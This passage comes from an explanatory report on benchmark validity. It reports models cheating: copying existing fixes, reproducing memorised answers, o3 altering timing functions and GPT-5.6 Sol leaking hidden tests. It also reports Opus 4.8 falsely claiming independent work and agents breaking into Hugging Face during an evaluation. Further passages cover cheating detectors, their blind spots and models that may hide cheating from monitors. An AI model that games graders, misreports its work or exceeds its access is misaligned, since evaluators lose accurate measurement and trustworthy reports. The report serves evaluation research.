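If the model had needed the fix for all 401 of those tasks, at most 236 of its original passes would have remained, and its score would have been about 32%. It scored 73%, so it must have passed many of the 401 without looking up the answer. Even if it kept all 236 other passes and solved all 94 tasks it had failed before, 534 − 236 − 94 = 204 passes must have come from the 401, or about half of those tasks. If it kept the 236 but solved none of the 94, the number is 298, or about three-quarters.

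Opus 4.8 therefore often copied a fix that it could probably have worked out. Subtracting all the retrieved passes from its score would be wrong, because retrieving a fix doesn't show that the model couldn't have written it. Looking for an existing fix is also sensible in ordinary programming, and Jain accepts that some benchmarks should allow it. Copying is a problem here because people read a SWE-bench Pro score as evidence that a model can repair bugs nobody has fixed yet.

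Closing the sources also changed the order of the models. Cursor repeated the test on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, and published scores for 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting. These are five of them:

| Model and setting | Open access | Closed access | Fall in points | Rank, open to closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 | 1 to 1 |
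| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 | 3 to 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 | 9 to 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 | 10 to 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 | 15 to 8 |

With open access, Opus 4.8 appeared to be about 15 points better than Opus 4.6. With closed access, the lead was only six points.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a model that competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and it recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro and dropped to last place in the Multilingual list.

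### What a closed run can get wrong

Closing access can itself cause failures. A model may need to read a library's documentation or download a sample file, and programmers often check a project's history to learn why someone wrote a line of code. A model can also waste time on requests that the harness blocks. The result for Opus 4.6 suggests that the restrictions did little harm by themselves, at least to a model that rarely relied on the web. Newer models may depend more on legitimate lookups.

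Running the same model with open and closed access on tasks that have no public solution would help separate the two effects. If closed access lowered its score by three points on those tasks, the restrictions themselves would probably account for about three of the 14 points on SWE-bench Pro.

Models can also find answers in a closed run. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, found models using the version history and GitHub to get the answers to SWE-bench Pro. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS explains that it moved the history to a hidden folder and blocked five GitHub addresses, and warns that stronger models may find other routes. A model could search the disk for the folder or find the code on another website. Blocking everything except a short list of approved sites, as Cursor did, is safer. Even then, the approved sites may distribute later versions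 of the software the model has to repair, so the harness should restrict versions as well as addresses.

Everything else should stay the same between the two runs. CAIS scored the small GPT-5.4 nano at 37.4% with a basic command-line harness and at 52.1% with OpenAI's Codex. That gap is about as large as the fall for Opus 4.8, so changing the harness and the access together could hide the effect of either. Jain notes that models tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping, so the prompt should stay the same too. Cursor's containers also predated a SWE-bench fix that removes future changes from the version history, so newer containers should leak fewer of those changes.

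### Answers recalled from training

A closed run stops a model from looking up answers, but the model can still reproduce any solutions that were in its training data. Some of Opus 4.8's 73% could therefore come from memorization.

OpenAI first noticed this problem in its own models on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instruction didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model noted that Django might have added `edit_only` around version 4.1. It had apparently seen the release notes, so it knew what the hidden tests would check.

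OpenAI then tested three models for memorised solutions: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It used a fourth model, GPT-5, as the questioner:

1. GPT-5 received a task's ID, description, reference solution and tests.
2. It questioned the other model over 15 turns, changing its approach in response to the answers. It could also write the opening words of the other model's reply.
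3. After each turn, a judging model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

The last check is necessary because the questioner knows the solution, and a model that repeats a detail from the question hasn't remembered anything.

All three models had memorized some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID, produced the exact change to a rule for valid usernames, which replaced `$` with `\Z` at the end of a pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 produced the full fix for a task after a hint that the program shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. A programmer could guess most of that fix from the hint. The stronger evidence is that the model also added a check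 for a missing password, which was in the original fix but not in the hint.

This kind of test can show that a model has seen a solution, but not that the model used it during a benchmark run. If the model doesn't give the solution, it may still have seen it, since a different question might have worked. OpenAI published examples but not the share of the 500 tasks that each model remembered, so nobody can use the test to correct the scores. On SWE-bench Pro, the same method found fewer and weaker cases, and no model reproduced a complete solution. Recall is therefore probably a smaller problem in Cursor's study, although OpenAI tested older models.

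A second method is to look for signs of memory in the code that a model writes during the benchmark. Endor Labs, a software security company, used it on a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can write working, secure code. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the company's reviewers confirmed 182 cases of cheating across the agents it had tested, 137 of them recall from training. The best signs were long comments that matched the original word for word, copied typing errors, and official vulnerability numbers that appeared nowhere in the task. Good programmers who independently write the same one-line fix are unlikely to explain it in the same words.

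In six of the remaining cases, the model found a corrected copy of the software already in its container. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 opened an installed version of Mako, a library for generating web pages, and read the fixed function. It wrote that this version confirmed a solution it had worked out independently, then copied the function character for character. The trajectory contained no earlier draft or plan, so an auditor that trusted the model's account would have missed the copying.

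After Endor Labs removed the cheating and corrected some scoring errors, the share of tasks for which Opus 4.8 in Claude Code wrote working code fell from 80.7% to 73.7%. The share that also passed the security tests fell from 23.5% to 14.5%.

Whether recall should count as cheating is debatable. Compagna points out that human programmers also use what they remember. The benchmark's prompt forbade recovering an existing fix by any method, but a model may be unable to tell a memory from its own idea. Either way, a remembered fix is poor evidence that the model can repair an unfamiliar program. Checking for copied comments catches only the most obvious cases, because a model can remember how a fix works and write it in its own style without copying the comments. Compagna suggests renaming and rearranging the code in each task so that models are less likely to recognise it.

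### Scoring runs in which the model cheated

When a maintainer knows that a model cheated, someone has to decide how to score the run. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and detected reward hacking in about 1% of all attempts, according to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. The rate varied greatly between tasks. In one task, which asked the model to speed up an operation on a graphics processor, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts (21%). For example, it replaced the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time.

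Both figures are needed because the 21% alone would exaggerate how often o3 cheated overall, and the 1% alone would hide a task whose raw scores were unreliable. METR scored successful hacks as zero.

By June 2026, this choice could change the whole result. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

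METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways. This horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The table shows the three calculations beside an invented example in which a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two.

| Treatment of cheating | Invented example | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon | 95% interval |
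|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 3 of 5 (60%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 8 of 10 (80%) | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the invented example, the model succeeds on more or less than half of the long tasks depending on the treatment, so the estimated horizon is either above or below their length.

Each way of scoring cheating attempts relies on a doubtful assumption. Counting them as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, which Cursor's results show is often wrong. Counting them as successes assumes it could have solved every one. Leaving them out assumes the remaining attempts are representative, but a model may cheat mostly on tasks it finds hard. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why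 the interval is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest could still be too high because any cheating METR missed counts as success. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and OpenAI's other benchmark results don't show such a large jump in ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only that figure could easily mistake it for a firm result.

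A better remedy is to fix the weakness the model exploited and rerun those tasks, which replaces the assumption with data. This takes time, and the model may find another weakness. Until the rerun is done, the score should appear with its alternatives and the share of runs that involved cheating. METR's post is a useful example of such reporting, though OpenAI had to approve it before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

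### How reliable cheating detectors are

All these corrections depend on finding the runs in which the model cheated. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests how well models can find them. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 coding conversations, 249 of which contain no cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and three software engineers reviewed them.

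The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one conversation at a time and 63% when it compared several. The paper's "detection rate" is a macro F1 score, not the share of cheating that the model caught. F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either one is low. Macro F1 is normally the average of the F1 for cheating runs and the F1 for honest ones. If it was calculated that way here, random guessing would score about 50%, because the set is split about evenly between cheating and honest runs.

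A detector can score badly because it is too cautious. When Opus 4.5 judged conversations one at a time, everything it flagged was real cheating, but it missed most of the remaining cheating. Its flags would be reliable enough to act on, but a run it didn't flag could still involve cheating. Comparing ten conversations raised its score by 34 points, and detectors were better at naming the type of cheating when most of the other conversations in the group were honest. It therefore makes sense to show an auditor several runs together, including some that a person has confirmed as honest.

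Detectors often classified cheating as legitimate because the user had accepted the result or the agent had openly described what it did. An auditor's instructions should therefore state that neither makes a run legitimate. Asking several models to vote may not help much, since the three best detectors gave the same verdict on 90.9% of the conversations and probably make many of the same mistakes.

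TRACE conversations average only 26 messages, which makes them far shorter than many real runs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, HackBench, built from 169 trajectories in which agents carried out AI research. The median trajectory contains over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. The detector has to identify exactly which commands are hacks.

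| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

These numbers are averages over trajectories, so the F1 can be lower than both the precision and the recall. They also understate how well a detector flags runs, because a detector that correctly flags a run but identifies the wrong command gets no credit.

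Two features of HackBench make detecting real hacks look easier than it is. In 128 of the trajectories, a model inserted the hack into an honest run. The other 41 contain natural hacks, but GPT-5.6 Sol found the candidates, so any kind of cheating it can't recognise is missing. Because every trajectory contains a hack, the benchmark also can't measure how often a detector wrongly flags an honest run.

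A detector's false positives matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose a detector catches 70% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 1% of 1,000 runs involve cheating, it catches seven of the ten cheating runs but also flags about 50 honest ones, so only 12% of its flags are right. If half the runs involve cheating, 93% of its flags are right. A detector that is dependable for a model that cheats constantly could therefore be nearly useless for one that cheats as rarely as o3 did.

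### Evidence from outside the transcript

Some cheating is hard to detect from a transcript, which shows the commands a model issued but may not show which files the grader read or where the final result came from. Zheng and colleagues built BenchShield to record this information from outside the model's environment. In their own tests, it identified reward hacking with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector that had only the transcript.

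An example from BenchShield shows why the extra records help. In a task that required a mathematical proof, the model tried to edit some stored files that the checker might use, then gave up. It later submitted a false proof containing a setting that switched off the checker's most important test, and the proof passed. The transcript contains both attempts, but only the second affected the score. BenchShield can distinguish them because it can trace what actually reached the grader. It labels runs with too little evidence "inconclusive".

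These records aren't always enough to tell whether a pass was earned. In the telecom task, the copied file reached the grader by the permitted route, so the grading records showed nothing unusual. Someone still had to recognise that the downloaded files were the answers.

Two other methods rely less on a model's judgment of a transcript. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes test environments that deliberately include known opportunities to cheat. Software can detect with certainty whether the model takes one, but it doesn't check for other kinds of cheating. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measures how much reasoning a model needs to reach its answer, since a shortcut usually takes less effort than a real solution, and this can help when the model never mentions the shortcut. This method is also called TRACE, but it is unrelated to the set of 517 conversations.

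### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes tell they are being tested, and this may change how they behave. In a SWE-bench Multilingual task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program, an agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. Jain reports that the agent concluded someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

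The clue came from a carelessly set up environment, and a maintainer could remove it by installing the older version. Other clues are harder to remove, such as a task's close resemblance to a well-known public benchmark. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about the evaluation environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

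A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. Li and colleagues found that agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. The agents may be following clear rules, or they may infer from the prohibition that someone is checking. A maintainer can test this by running the same tasks with and without the prohibition, and by checking whether the model also obeys it in ordinary work that doesn't look like a test.

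METR doesn't think that a drop in visible cheating would necessarily be reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, and METR took some comfort that OpenAI had caught the misbehaviour through its monitoring and reported it. A later model with a cleaner record might be more honest, or it might have learned to hide its cheating from the monitors. METR credits OpenAI with not training GPT-5.6 Sol on its written reasoning, since punishing a model for admitting that it intends to cheat could teach it to stop admitting it. Outside testers can't confirm from a model's answers alone whether a developer has avoided such training, and METR argues that they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

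## How to have models write harder tests

A benchmark is of little use once models have memorised its answers or can pass nearly all its tasks, so maintainers eventually need harder tasks, which models can now write quickly. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) describe agents that turn a written specification into working software-engineering tasks, in an average of 36 minutes and for $0.79 per task. They add that a task can run properly and still be invalid, so someone has to check that the tasks are valid.

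### What makes a harder test useful

Li and colleagues, who made HackBench, also built AutoBenchmark, a system in which an agent writes tests for other agents. They warn that low scores are weak evidence that a test is good, because broken tasks and faulty graders also lower scores. An agent that aimed only to make other models fail could write impossible tasks.

A good test therefore has to meet several conditions. Each task needs a correct solution that the grader accepts. The difficulty should come from the ability the test is meant to measure, so a history question shouldn't be hard because of confusing wording. The model shouldn't have seen the answer before. Models of different ability should also get different scores, so the test can't be so hard that every model gets zero.

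A different group, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, turned some of these aims into formulas so that a program could search for good tests:

Difficulty = 1 − the best model's accuracy

Separability = the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean

Novelty = 1 − the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracies

If three models score 40%, 60% and 80%, difficulty is 20% and separability is about 13 points. If they score 2%, 3% and 4%, difficulty rises to 96%, but separability falls below one point, and a little noise could reverse the models' ranking.

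To measure novelty, AutoBencher predicts each model's accuracy from its results on older benchmarks. A test scores high if the actual ranking of models differs from the predicted one. MMLU scores low because its ranking had a 94% correlation with that of ARC, an older benchmark. The novelty score doesn't show whether a model has seen the questions before, and none of the formulas measures validity.

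### Searching for topics where models fail

AutoBencher used GPT-4 to write questions in fields such as history and economics. For knowledge questions, it worked like this:

1. GPT-4 proposed five topics.
2. A filter removed topics whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 500,000 views.
3. GPT-4 read the relevant articles and wrote questions with answers.
4. Another model answered the questions without the articles.
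5. GPT-4 saw that model's accuracy on each topic and proposed five more topics.

After eight rounds, AutoBencher chose the topic with the best combination of difficulty, separability and novelty and wrote a larger set of questions about it. A full run cost about $15.

The third step lets a model write questions it might not be able to answer from memory. In mathematics, GPT-4 wrote Python code to calculate each answer, while the other model had to answer without the code.

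The best model's error rate rose from 10.3% on history questions written by people to 44.0% on AutoBencher's. Without the feedback in the fifth step, the error rate on AutoBencher's history questions was only 25.7%. Human reviewers found that about 5% of the generated answers were wrong overall, and 6.7% in history.

The new questions also changed the rankings. Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average in economics but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. One question was about a by-product of Ford's decision to raise wages, and the answer in the key was that workers could afford to become customers. "Fewer workers quit" would also be a good answer. An unexpected ranking can therefore reflect a gap in a model's knowledge or questions with several good answers.

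AutoBenchmark applies the same kind of search to research tasks that can take an agent hours. In its experiments, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote ten tasks at a time, each with an environment, a reference solution and a grader. The harness ran the reference solutions first and sent the tasks back for repair if the score was below 0.9. Two models then attempted the tasks, and a reviewer judged the benchmark's construct validity, correctness, feasibility, usefulness and overall quality. Each new version built on the earlier version on which models had scored lowest, among those that had passed review on all five criteria.

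The reviews found faults that didn't show in the scores. One set of tasks gave away answers in files that were supposed to contain neutral evidence. Another cited a book chapter, but the file saved for it was a university home page. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but the reviewer judged it infeasible. The search went back to the third version and eventually reached 43.5 with a version that passed every review.

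A search like this can also produce tasks that are hard only for the models it used for feedback. Li and colleagues therefore tested each version on Nvidia's Nemotron, whose results never went back to the writer. Nemotron also scored lower on the harder benchmarks, which suggests that the difficulty was general. But Muse Spark both wrote and reviewed the tasks, so it could have missed its own mistakes.

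Agents also have trouble writing graders. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked agents to write a complete set of tests for each of 165 applications, working only from written specifications. The researchers then ran the tests on versions of the applications with deliberate faults. The best agent's tests caught only 55% of the faulty versions, and the tests from four of the six agents caught fewer than 40%. A benchmark writer with a reference solution might do better, but a generated coding task could still easily have a grader that passes incorrect work.

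### Rewriting existing tasks

Changing an existing task is often easier than inventing one. *RTL-BenchMT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with benchmarks in which models write code that describes computer chips. One agent rewrote each task's description in four styles, such as a tutorial or a formal specification, and another checked that the meaning hadn't changed. A model that passes the original but fails a rewritten version may have learned the original wording.

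Accuracy fell by 9.6% for CodeV, a model trained specifically for chip design, but only slightly for GPT-4o. Meta's Llama improved by up to 6.1%, so the rewriting made some tasks easier for at least one model. Results also vary by chance. A model with a 50% chance of passing each version will pass the original and fail the rewrite 25% of the time, even if it has memorised nothing. Running the original several times would show how much of the change comes from chance.

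Rewording a task also leaves its solution unchanged, so a model that recognises the task can still recall the answer. Rewording is better for detecting whether a model relies on the wording than for making a memorised task new.

A maintainer can also keep the task and add stricter tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. On the stricter tests, an agent from Sonar scored 64.2%, down from 75.0%, and mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.8%, down from 74.2%. The gap between them grew from 0.8 to 7.4 points.

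Some of the solutions that newly failed were probably incomplete. But the original benchmark already had tests that rejected correct work, and adding tests can make that problem worse. To judge the drop, someone has to read a sample of the newly rejected solutions and check whether they are wrong.

### Planting known errors

A model can create a test by inserting an error into sound work and asking another model to find it. The inserted error is the answer, so the first model doesn't have to work one out, as it would if it wrote a question. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used this method on machine-learning papers.

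They started with 623 papers from a 2025 conference. Peer reviewers had already accepted the papers, which made serious existing errors less likely, and the papers were recent enough that most of the models had probably not trained on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 then each worked through the same process:

1. The model listed a paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it changed one or more passages to introduce an error that undermined the claim.
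3. A fresh copy of the model removed errors that were invalid or too easy.
4. The program inserted each remaining error into the paper, and the model marked every passage that the error affected.
5. Another fresh copy read the altered paper and tried to find the error. The researchers discarded any error that it found.

Only about 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors survived the whole process. After the researchers kept one error per paper from each model, they had 713 paper-error pairs.

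The models under test could each submit up to ten suspicious passages, in order of importance. GPT-5 did best, finding the planted error in 39.1% of cases, or 9.0% with only one guess. The models are from 2025, so the scores don't show what current ones can do.

Known errors make grading easier but not perfect. People checked 59 errors from each model and judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid. Some of the rest only restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper. A model could also get no credit for finding a real mistake that the peer reviewers had missed.

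The benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms either. A model that submits one correct passage and nine wrong ones gets full credit, although a person using it to review a paper would have to read all ten. Adding unaltered papers would help show how often a model reports an error where nobody planted one, though someone would have to check whether those papers were sound.

### Generating tests of behaviour

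Some tests measure what a model is willing to do instead of what it knows. AutoBencher also generated harmful requests, such as questions about cryptocurrency scams, and counted how often models failed to refuse. It searched for broad kinds of request that models would answer, such as how to repeat a historical disaster. Models gave unsafe answers to 38% of its requests, compared with 28% for HarmBench and 8% for XSTest, two human-written safety benchmarks.

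These tests don't need an answer key because the right response is always to refuse, as long as the request is harmful. Human reviewers judged 98.4% of the requests harmful. Some are debatable, such as a request for a way to disable a car's engine in a film scene. If a model answers that request, the score may reflect what the writer counted as harmful more than how safe the model is.

### Why keeping only the failures is dangerous

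A maintainer can find hard tasks by generating a large set, running a strong model on it and keeping the tasks the model gets wrong. But this also keeps broken tasks.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tasks, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. A second model solves 90% of the 950 valid tasks, and the grader marks it wrong on all 50 others. Keeping only its failures gives:

Valid tasks kept = 950 × 0.10 = 95

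Flawed tasks kept = 50

Flawed share = 50 / (95 + 50) = 34%

The error rate has risen from 5% to 34%, although no new errors have appeared. On the remaining set, a perfect model would pass only the 95 valid tasks and score 66%, and the other 34% could be mistaken for room for improvement.

The problem gets worse as the filtering model gets better. If e is the original share of flawed tasks, a is the model's accuracy on valid tasks, and the grader rejects every attempt at a flawed one:

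Flawed share after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

With 5% of the original tasks flawed, the results are:

| Filtering model's accuracy on valid tasks | Flawed share of the tasks kept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

Keeping only the tasks that several models all fail has the same effect, because a valid task drops out once any model solves it. The formula overstates the danger if models sometimes pass flawed tasks, as they did on SWE-bench Pro.

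A chip-design study by Wang, Liu and colleagues shows how common the problem is. They collected the tasks that every model they tested consistently failed. An agent looked for flaws in those tasks, and engineers checked what it found.

| Benchmark | Tasks that all models failed | Confirmed as flawed | Accuracy of Claude 3.7 on the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval Machine v1 | 13 | 11 (85%) | 76.9% |
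| VerilogEval Human v1 | 21 | 14 (67%) | 80.1% |
| VerilogEval Human v2 | 18 | 8 (44%) | 76.3% |
| RTLLM v1.1 | 8 | 5 (63%) | 70.0% |
| CVDP cid002 | 11 | 4 (36%) | 21.3% |
| CVDP cid003 | 28 | 5 (18%) | 39.0% |

Altogether, 47 of the 99 failed tasks were flawed. The share was lower on the two CVDP benchmarks, where Claude 3.7 solved far fewer tasks. This fits the formula, because when models often fail valid tasks, a failure is weaker evidence of a flaw. The groups are small, though, and the total counts some problems twice because the two VerilogEval Human benchmarks are versions of the same benchmark.

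A task can also be both flawed and hard. On VerilogEval Human v1, 14 of the 156 tasks (9.0%) were flawed, but repairing them raised GPT-4o's score by only 3.8 points and didn't raise Claude 3.7's at all. Either the repairs were incomplete or the models couldn't solve many of those tasks even with clear instructions.

FLAWS also has a filter of this kind, which keeps a planted error only if the model that planted it couldn't find it. Gemini missed 53% of the errors it planted. If those included every invalid error, the filter would have raised the share of invalid errors from about 5% to the 10% seen in the human check. This estimate is rough because the check covered only 59 errors. AutoBencher reduces the risk by selecting whole topics instead of single questions, so it also keeps questions that the model answered correctly.

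The best remedy is to review every task that survives the filter, which in the example means reading 145 tasks instead of 1,000. Reviewers should work out each answer before seeing the key. Even then, a review that caught 80% of the flawed tasks and rejected no sound ones would leave 10 flawed tasks among 105, or about 10%, twice the original rate. Checking the whole set before filtering helps too, for example by running every reference solution through the grader. To keep the final error rate under 5% without a later review, the maintainer in the example would have to start with no more than about five flawed tasks in 1,000.

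### Tasks that don't need a known answer

A benchmark can avoid wrong answer keys by using problems whose solutions a computer can check, even if nobody has solved them yet. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) does this with 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of them unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open.

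In FrontierMath Erdős, the model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows. Because a disproof also counts, a false conjecture is still a fair task. In Epoch AI's other benchmark of open problems, the model has to produce a particular object, such as a graph with certain properties, and Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of those tasks may be unsolvable. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids unsolvable tasks, although a conjecture could still be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

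The grading is designed for a model that tries to cheat:

1. The model writes its proof in a container with no network access.
2. Only the text of the proof goes to a second container, which has a clean copy of Lean.
3. A program called Comparator checks that the proof ends in exactly the required statement, with the same definitions and no extra assumptions.
4. Comparator runs the entire proof through the kernel again.

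The last step should stop the trick BenchShield describes, because a setting that turns off the check while the model is working doesn't affect the final check.

Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none. By AutoBencher's formulas, the benchmark's difficulty is 97%, but its separability is less than one point, and it can't rank the four models that scored zero.

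Further attempts suggest that Astra's two successes weren't luck. It solved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. With larger budgets and different settings, it solved three more, which the official score leaves out because the other models didn't get the same chances. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Some of the difficulty comes from writing the proof in Lean, which isn't quite the ability most readers care about. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem. The ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

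### When the formal statement is wrong

Comparator can confirm that a model proved the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. Of the 68 statements, 50 came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. Epoch AI warned in its announcement that its staff weren't Lean experts and that errors might remain. It said it was looking for more expert reviewers.

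A small omission can make a famous problem trivial. One conjecture in the benchmark says that for every whole number n greater than 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/x. If a formal version left out "greater than 2", a model could disprove it with n = 2, because 4/2 is 2 and the largest possible sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. Comparator would accept the disproof, and the model would get credit even though it hadn't solved the original problem.

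The choice of definition matters even when nobody has made a mistake. In an earlier project, an agent worked on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. One problem used the word "density", which has several meanings in mathematics. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. Whether the problem counts as solved depends on which version goes into the benchmark.

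A wrong answer key usually makes a task look too hard, so it turns up among the failures, but a wrong formal statement that makes a problem easier turns up among the successes. If one of the 68 statements had been accidentally trivial and Astra had solved it along with the two real ones, a third of its successes would have been false. So few successes are easy to check, and Bloom has written explanations of all five of Astra's solutions. A misstatement that makes a problem harder could go unnoticed for much longer.

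Open problems also get solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by October 29, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The models tested so far all have training cutoffs before these solutions came out, so they couldn't have learned them. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out any conjecture solved before a model's cutoff and compare all the models on the rest.

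### What people still have to supply

Someone has to decide which ability is worth measuring. In AutoBenchmark, Li and colleagues had an agent make that choice and work entirely alone in one run. In other runs, a person gave it either one sentence of direction or a detailed specification and a selection of source material. They then tested Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in the search, on the best version from each run.

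| Direction from a person | Ability tested | Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chosen by the agent | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Judging whether authors have answered a reviewer's criticism | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and sources | Same | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 |
| Detailed specification and sources | Same | 84.4 |

Detailed direction made both benchmarks harder, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the sources. Each benchmark has only ten tasks, and the result without direction comes from a single run. A lower score also doesn't prove that the person chose a more valuable ability to test.

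People can also help when an agent gets stuck. On a third benchmark, about faults that quietly make a trained model worse, Muse Spark still scored above 92 on the tasks it had written after five rounds. Li and colleagues then split the run in two, and in one half a person told the agent to use jobs that took several hours, build each task from complete files instead of excerpts, and grade solutions by how the repaired code behaved. Nemotron eventually scored 48.8 on that version and 83.8 on the one without advice. None of the advice changed the ability being tested, so the added difficulty came from knowing how to build a realistic task.

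An automatic rule can replace some of this judgment, but not very well. AutoBencher used Wikipedia views to estimate how much a topic mattered, but views measure popularity. *AutoDataBench* (2026) describes how a data team reads a model's failed attempts and writes new tasks that target those weaknesses. This finds what a particular model does badly, but someone still has to decide which weaknesses are important.

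The choice of problems affects what a score means even when the grading is sound. Bloom calls his selection of Erdős problems personal and subjective. Seven of the 68 conjectures involve Sidon sets, which are collections of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. He acknowledges that one new idea could conceivably settle all seven. Another three are rival answers to a single question, so proving one would disprove the other two. A model could therefore gain several points from one discovery that might have earned it none on a different mathematician's list.

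## How to keep the evaluator separate from the model under test

Correcting a benchmark can change its scores as much as choosing its problems can. A company may use its own model to audit a benchmark and then publish that model's score on the corrected version. This raises the question of whether AI critique is useful only when the evaluator is separate from the model under test.

A correct flag is useful whoever raises it, as long as someone can check it. But an auditor with a connection to the model under test can distort a score even if every flag is correct, because the auditor also chooses which parts of the benchmark to examine.

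### Three kinds of separation

Separation of model means that the auditor is neither the model under test nor a closely related one, such as a smaller version from the same company.

Separation of information means giving the auditor and the model under test only the information each needs for its job. The auditor doesn't need to know which model made an attempt or whether the attempt passed. The model under test shouldn't have access to the answer key or control over the grader.

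Separation of interest means that the people who decide which flags to accept don't gain from the result.

A benchmark can have one kind of separation without the others. If OpenAI used Anthropic's Claude to audit a benchmark on which OpenAI reports scores, the auditing model would be separate from the models under test, but OpenAI would still have a stake in the result. A university that used an OpenAI model for the same audit would remove that conflict of interest but lose the separation between models. In both cases, the auditor might still see which tasks OpenAI's models had failed.

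### Why auditing only the failures raises the score

Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, and 10 of its 30 failures are on tasks that are truly flawed. Removing those ten gives:

70 / 90 = 77.8%

Now suppose the model's developer also removes ten valid tasks that the model failed, because an auditor wrongly called them unfair. The score becomes:

70 / 80 = 87.5%

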